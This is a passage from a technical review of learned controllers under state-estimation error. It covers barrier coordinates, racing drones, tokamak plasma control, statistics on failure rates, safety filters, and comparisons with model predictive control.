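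They replace each state variable x with a new coordinate s that becomes infinite at the limits. For limits of −0.1 and 0.1, it is

s = log((0.1 + x)/(0.1 − x)).

As long as s stays finite, x stays inside its limits. The policy can therefore learn in the new coordinates as if there were no limits, and the proof only has to show that s remains bounded.

Estimation errors make this harder because s is more sensitive to x near a limit. In the middle of the range, an error of 0.001 in x changes s by 0.02. Between x = 0.098 and x = 0.099, the same error changes s by 0.70, 35 times as much. An ordinary estimator that is accurate in x can therefore give the policy very wrong values of s where safety matters most. Mahmud and colleagues solve this with an estimator that compares its prediction with the measurement in the new coordinates, so it corrects errors near a limit more strongly.

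The policy comes from an approximate value function with adjustable weights. Using a model of the machine, the program checks how well this function satisfies the Bellman equation at many chosen states, without visiting them, and adjusts the weights accordingly. The proof treats the state, the estimation error and the weight errors as one system. If all three start small enough and the design meets several conditions, they stay bounded and settle near zero.

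The researchers tested the method on a simulated F-16 with three state variables and a sensor for only one of them, the angle of attack. All three variables had to stay between −0.1 and 0.1. The initial estimate of the pitch rate was wrong by 0.05, half the distance to the limit. The aircraft stayed within its limits, and the estimation errors fell to zero.

This is a weak test, however, because the published equations describe an aircraft that returns to zero by itself. From the same starting point, all three variables stay below half their limits even if the controller does nothing. The simulation also has no sensor noise.

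The method needs an exact linear model, so it loses the main practical advantage of training on errors. Each sensor must measure a state variable directly, and each limit must be a fixed range for one variable, which rules out a braking limit that depends on both distance and speed. Mahmud and colleagues also found the method sensitive to the initial guesses for the policy and the value function, and they warn that effects missing from the model could still cause violations.

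## Where the approaches disagree and what real machines show

Researchers usually can't know the true state of a physical machine or repeat a test on it thousands of times, as they can in simulation. Much of the hardware evidence for learned controllers comes from racing drones and fusion experiments. None of the learned controllers below has a proof that the true state stays within its limits, but their successes and crashes provide evidence on four questions that researchers disagree about.

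### Racing drones

Swift, the racing drone built by Kaufmann and colleagues, estimated its motion from a camera and inertial sensors, but such estimates drift at high speed. A neural network located the racing gates in the camera's images, and a Kalman filter used the gates' known positions to correct the drift. The reward included a bonus for keeping the next gate in view, which makes the estimate more accurate.

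Swift set the fastest race time, half a second ahead of the best human. It lost four races by hitting a gate, four by colliding with the other drone, and two because it was slower.

Making a policy more reliable can make a drone slower, as Bahnam and colleagues found with their competition drone. The fastest of their six policies flew two laps in 16.56 seconds. The most reliable took at least 23 seconds and completed 38 of 43 flights, and the team blames most of the failures on development or hardware problems. They had trained it with smaller gates and a lower speed setting, which in effect gave it a wider margin.

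### Fusion experiments

A tokamak uses magnetic coils to confine hot plasma in a ring-shaped vessel. Tall plasmas hold their heat better but are vertically unstable, so a small displacement grows exponentially, sometimes within a millisecond, unless the coils correct it. No sensor measures the plasma's shape directly, so a conventional control system estimates it from magnetic readings and then calculates the coil voltages.

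*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) replaced both steps with one neural network on TCV, a Swiss tokamak. The network receives 72 magnetic readings and the coil currents 10,000 times per second, and sets the voltages of all 19 coils. During training, a run ended with a large negative reward if it broke a limit, such as the maximum coil current. The simulator also varied the plasma's properties between runs, without giving them to the network as inputs.

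In a test that changed the plasma's current, position and shape, the typical error in the plasma's boundary was 0.75 cm, well within the goal of 2 cm. But this error was calculated from a reconstruction of the boundary that is accurate to only about 1 cm, so even after the experiment nobody knew the true state exactly.

Later work extended the approach to other machines and tasks. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used it to steer plasmas away from an instability on the American tokamak DIII-D. On the same machine, *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) controlled the plasma's shape directly from raw sensor readings. The newer policies in that paper usually kept the plasma's centre within 0.7 cm of the target. The vertical error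 was larger, about 4 cm, for the point where the plasma's boundary crosses itself.

An older policy from the same project shows what can go wrong outside the training conditions. It had trained mostly on plasmas that were cooling down. When it controlled a plasma with stronger heating, the centre stayed in place, but the outer edge moved significantly closer to the vessel wall.

The most recent hardware test took place on EXL-50U, a tokamak run by the Chinese company ENN. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, trained a policy with PPO to control only the plasma's height. On seven discharges, they compared 100 milliseconds of the usual PID control with the next 100 milliseconds under the learned policy. Both typically kept the height within 1 to 5 mm of the target, and the learned policy used less voltage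 every time. In one discharge, the policy was still running as the plasma current fell, and its errors grew visibly.

The table compares how each project prepared its policy for imperfect measurements, what stood outside the policy, and what is known about failures.

| Machine | Measurement errors in training | Outside the policy | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift | Samples from a model of errors recorded over 50 seconds of flight | A standard flight controller that sets the motor speeds | Lost 4 of 25 races by hitting a gate |
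| MonoRace | None, but the drone's physical properties varied | No safety filter; the policy commands the motors directly | 5 of 43 flights with the most reliable policy, 2 of 7 with the time-trial winner |
| TCV | Delay and random noise measured on the machine | A conventional controller until a preset handover | Individual successful experiments, not a failure rate |
| DIII-D | Random noise measured on the machine | An optional fast controller for vertical position | Position errors for 11 discharges, not a failure rate |
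| EXL-50U | Simulated tests included bias, delay and correlated noise | A voltage limit, and conventional control outside a set time window | None within the window in more than ten discharges |

The outside controllers matter when judging these results. On DIII-D, the researchers switched off the fast vertical controller partway through one discharge and the plasma stayed just as steady, which is good evidence that the policy didn't depend on that controller, at least in those conditions. On EXL-50U, the policy had control for only a few hundred milliseconds at most in the published examples, so its success is little evidence of how it would perform at the start or end of a discharge.

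### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a machine fails in each run with probability p, independently of the other runs. The probability of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, the probability of 300 runs without a failure is 4.9%. So 300 such runs rule out failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but they are compatible with any lower rate.

When n runs all succeed and n is large, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million successful runs. The limit is 26% after ten successes, about as many as on EXL-50U, and 63% after the three successful flights with MonoRace's improved estimator.

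Results that include failures are just as uncertain. Five failures in 43 flights are consistent with a failure rate of about 4% to 25%, and two in seven with about 4% to 71%. These ranges overlap too much for these flights alone to show that the slower policy was more reliable than the time-trial winner.

The calculation also assumes that the test runs are independent and resemble later use. Three hundred laps in one hall under the same lights mainly show how the controller performs in that hall. Retraining the policy or changing the estimator restarts the count, because the old runs tested a different controller. Simulation can supply far more runs, but they can reveal only the failures that the simulator reproduces.

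### Can engineers know an error bound in advance?

A worst-case margin requires a bound ε on the estimation error before the machine runs. The argument for using such a margin is that engineers choose the sensors and the operating range, so they can measure errors in the conditions that matter. A new policy can cause new errors, but this problem was small for Swift. Kaufmann and colleagues recorded the errors again under the retrained policy and trained it a second time. In simulation, its distance from the gate centres changed by about 9 cm and its lap time by 0.02 seconds.

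The best argument against calculating ε from a sensor's specifications is the MonoRace crash, which happened because the accelerometer saturated. Vibration and noise, which such a calculation would have missed, pushed the readings past the sensor's 16g limit even though the motors could produce only 7g of thrust.

A second fault came from the camera cable, which bent under high thrust and picked up electrical interference. Over ten flights, the interference corrupted 8% to 75% of the images. On one flight, the drone flew more than 25 m without a valid image, passed through one gate and hit the next. Both faults occurred mainly at high acceleration, so recordings from slower flights would have given too small an error bound. The competition banned external tracking, so the team could not measure the true error on the track.

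Engineers can still detect many such faults. MonoRace's improved estimator switches to predicted accelerations when the measured ones differ from them by more than 22 m/s². With checks like this, the bound ε only has to hold until a check finds a fault, at which point a fallback takes over. This is more realistic than claiming that the bound holds under all circumstances, but the fallback must work with a poor estimate.

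A fair test would fix ε and the fault checks in advance, then run a faster policy in new conditions while an independent system records the true state. The claim fails if even one error above ε does not trigger a check early enough for the fallback to work.

When a policy maps sensor readings directly to actions, it isn't clear which error to bound. The networks on TCV and DIII-D map sensor readings to coil commands, and the drone policy of Verraest and colleagues maps images to actions. A safety filter for such a policy would need its own estimator and a bound on that estimator's error.

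### Is a low average violation rate enough?

Judging safety by averages makes the most sense when operators can tolerate a failure. In one series of 251 discharges on EXL-50U, 95 ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma. Loss of vertical control caused 77% of these, or about 29% of all discharges. A controller that halved this rate would be valuable even without a guarantee, and researchers could confirm the improvement within a few hundred discharges. Demanding zero risk would also rule out every controller whose estimation errors have no known maximum.

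The objection to judging safety by average cost is that later successes cannot make up for some failures. Assigning a huge cost to the destruction of a machine may not help, because training may never include it. If one run in 10,000 ends in a catastrophe, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 training runs will include none. The policy then has no catastrophes to learn from, and its measured average cost is misleadingly low.

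A policy with a high average success rate can also fail often under some conditions. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, tested a policy on 1,024 simulated start-ups of the Chinese tokamak EAST. It formed the required type of plasma in 86% of them. The success rate was at least 98% for target currents below 300 kA, but only 59% for higher currents. The researchers believe that some of the failed targets are impossible without extra heating. Even so, someone who mainly needs high currents would see a much higher failure rate than the overall 14%.

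With a long record of a particular machine's violations and the damage from each, engineers could largely determine whether the average is a good measure. It is if many small, repairable violations account for nearly all the damage. If one event could do more damage than all the others combined, engineers need a separate limit on the probability of that event, and they can't assume it is sufficiently unlikely because it is absent from a short record.

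The answer can therefore change as a technology matures. A research tokamak can tolerate disruptions that a power plant could not. For power plants, Subbotin and colleagues suggest defining a narrow range of normal operation and treating everything outside it as a failure that triggers the machine's protection system. The learned policy would then need good average performance inside the range, and the protection system would handle the rare dangerous cases.

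### How much speed is a guarantee worth?

Suppose a safety filter makes every run 5% longer but prevents all crashes, and recovering from a crash takes as long as K runs. The filter saves time overall if the crash rate multiplied by K is more than 0.05. At a crash rate of 12%, about that of MonoRace's most reliable policy, the filter saves time if recovery takes longer than about half a run. At a crash rate of 0.1%, recovery has to take longer than 50 runs.

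People who disagree about guarantees are often thinking of different machines. MonoRace's main event was a 15-minute time trial in which only the fastest time counted. A crash had little consequence, so it was reasonable to enter a policy that completed only five of its seven flights. The same choice would be unacceptable for a drone carrying medicine over a city, where a crash could kill someone.

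The best argument for a formal guarantee is that making a policy reliable without one also slows the drone. MonoRace's most reliable policy took at least 39% longer than the fastest and still failed in 12% of its flights. In simulation, filters that allow for estimation error have slowed a drone by only about 1%. If that held for a racing drone, a filter would slow it far less than choosing MonoRace's most reliable policy over the fastest.

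There may be no permitted path if the bound on position error is too large. A racing drone has to pass through openings 1.5 m wide, and if it is 30 cm wide, a bound above 60 cm rules out every path through them. The drone would then have to slow down to improve its estimate, or the engineers would have to accept a smaller bound and some risk that the actual error exceeds it.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flight tests of an F-16 fighter jet with a filter built on control barrier functions. The filter enforced limits on acceleration, altitude and location, alone and in combination, and changed the pilot's commands only when they were unsafe. The flights show that the method works on a real, very fast aircraft, but its guarantee still depends on the assumptions in its proof. The pilot was human, and a policy trained for maximum speed might push against the limits much more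 often, so we can't infer from the tests how much performance such a policy would lose with the filter.

The field still lacks a hardware test that compares one learned policy with and without a filter whose margin comes from measured estimation errors. The test should report the time per run, how often the filter intervened, and all crashes. A fair comparison would also include a policy retrained with the filter in place. Together with the cost of a crash, these figures would show whether the filter is worthwhile for that machine.

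### Does a learned policy still beat model predictive control?

*Model predictive control* (MPC) uses a model to plan a short sequence of actions, executes the first and then plans again. It can include limits directly in the plan, and engineers can change the task without retraining a network. Some of the apparent advantage of learned policies may come from better estimates or better preparation for errors, and MPC could benefit from these too.

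Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with other controllers in simulation. With exact states and simple dynamics, an MPC controller following a precomputed path had the fastest lap. With realistic errors, it could not complete a lap, while Swift could. They acknowledge that this comparison was not entirely fair, because only Swift had been trained for those errors, so they gave the other controllers the same error model. All of them improved, but only Swift reliably completed the track.

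A later drone experiment suggests that the estimator was a large part of the problem. In *On Your Own*, Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025) flew a real drone with MPC and onboard sensors. At first, sudden jumps in the position estimate made the drone unstable and caused crashes. A second filter then smoothed the estimate enough for aggressive flying by combining it with 500 inertial readings per second.

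In a hall with motion capture, this drone averaged 4.65 seconds per lap using its own estimates, slightly faster than a world champion's average of 4.71 seconds. But the champion's best lap was much faster, at 3.84 seconds against the drone's 4.40. With motion-capture positions, the drone averaged 4.44 seconds, so relying on its own estimates made it about 5% slower. It didn't crash in either test, but the test with its own estimates had only six laps.

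In a second hall without external tracking, the drone averaged 6.02 seconds and the champion 5.80. The drone crashed four times in 45 laps, and three of those crashes were collisions with the champion's drone. The track closely copied Swift's track, where Swift's best lap was 5.11 seconds. The MPC drone's best was 5.92 seconds, or 5.60 according to another table in the same paper.

The difference favours the learned policy, but the policy may not account for all of it. Swift had trained on errors measured with motion capture on its own track, an advantage the MPC drone did not have. Bosello and colleagues also planned their paths with a thrust limit of 3.8 times the drone's weight to allow for errors in the model, although the drone could produce about 7 times its weight. Swift's maximum thrust was 4.1 times its weight.

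Xing and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison, although only in simulation and without MPC or a safety filter. They tested three controllers with the same voltage limit and the same noisy, biased and delayed measurements. One was a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which uses a model to calculate the best linear response but, unlike MPC, doesn't plan around limits. The table gives the tracking error over time, where lower is better. An integral term corrects errors that persist, and PID always includes one.

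| Controller | Without integral term | With integral term |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 14.1 | 3.1 |
| LQR | 96.1 | 9.2 |
| PID | – | 6.7 |

PID beat the learned policy until the researchers added an integral term to that policy too. A comparison that leaves such a simple correction out of one controller can therefore rank the two incorrectly. These results come from one simulated discharge, so the final ranking is also uncertain.

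Learned policies have practical advantages that would remain even with better state estimates. MonoRace's network is small enough to run 500 times per second on the drone's flight controller. Subbotin and colleagues point out that training can use a slow, nonlinear simulator, while MPC needs a model fast enough to run during operation. They also expect future fusion plants to use both methods for different tasks.

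A shared safety filter would probably narrow the gap in speed. When both controllers request unsafe actions, the filter moves those actions towards the same limit, and the fastest behaviour is usually at that limit. To settle why the learned policy is faster, researchers could fly both controllers on the same drone, with the same estimator, filter and track, and give both teams the same error recordings and tuning time. If the learned policy were still clearly faster without crashing more, its advantage would come from how it chooses actions. If the gap disappeared, its earlier advantage probably came from flying closer to the limit or being better prepared for the errors.
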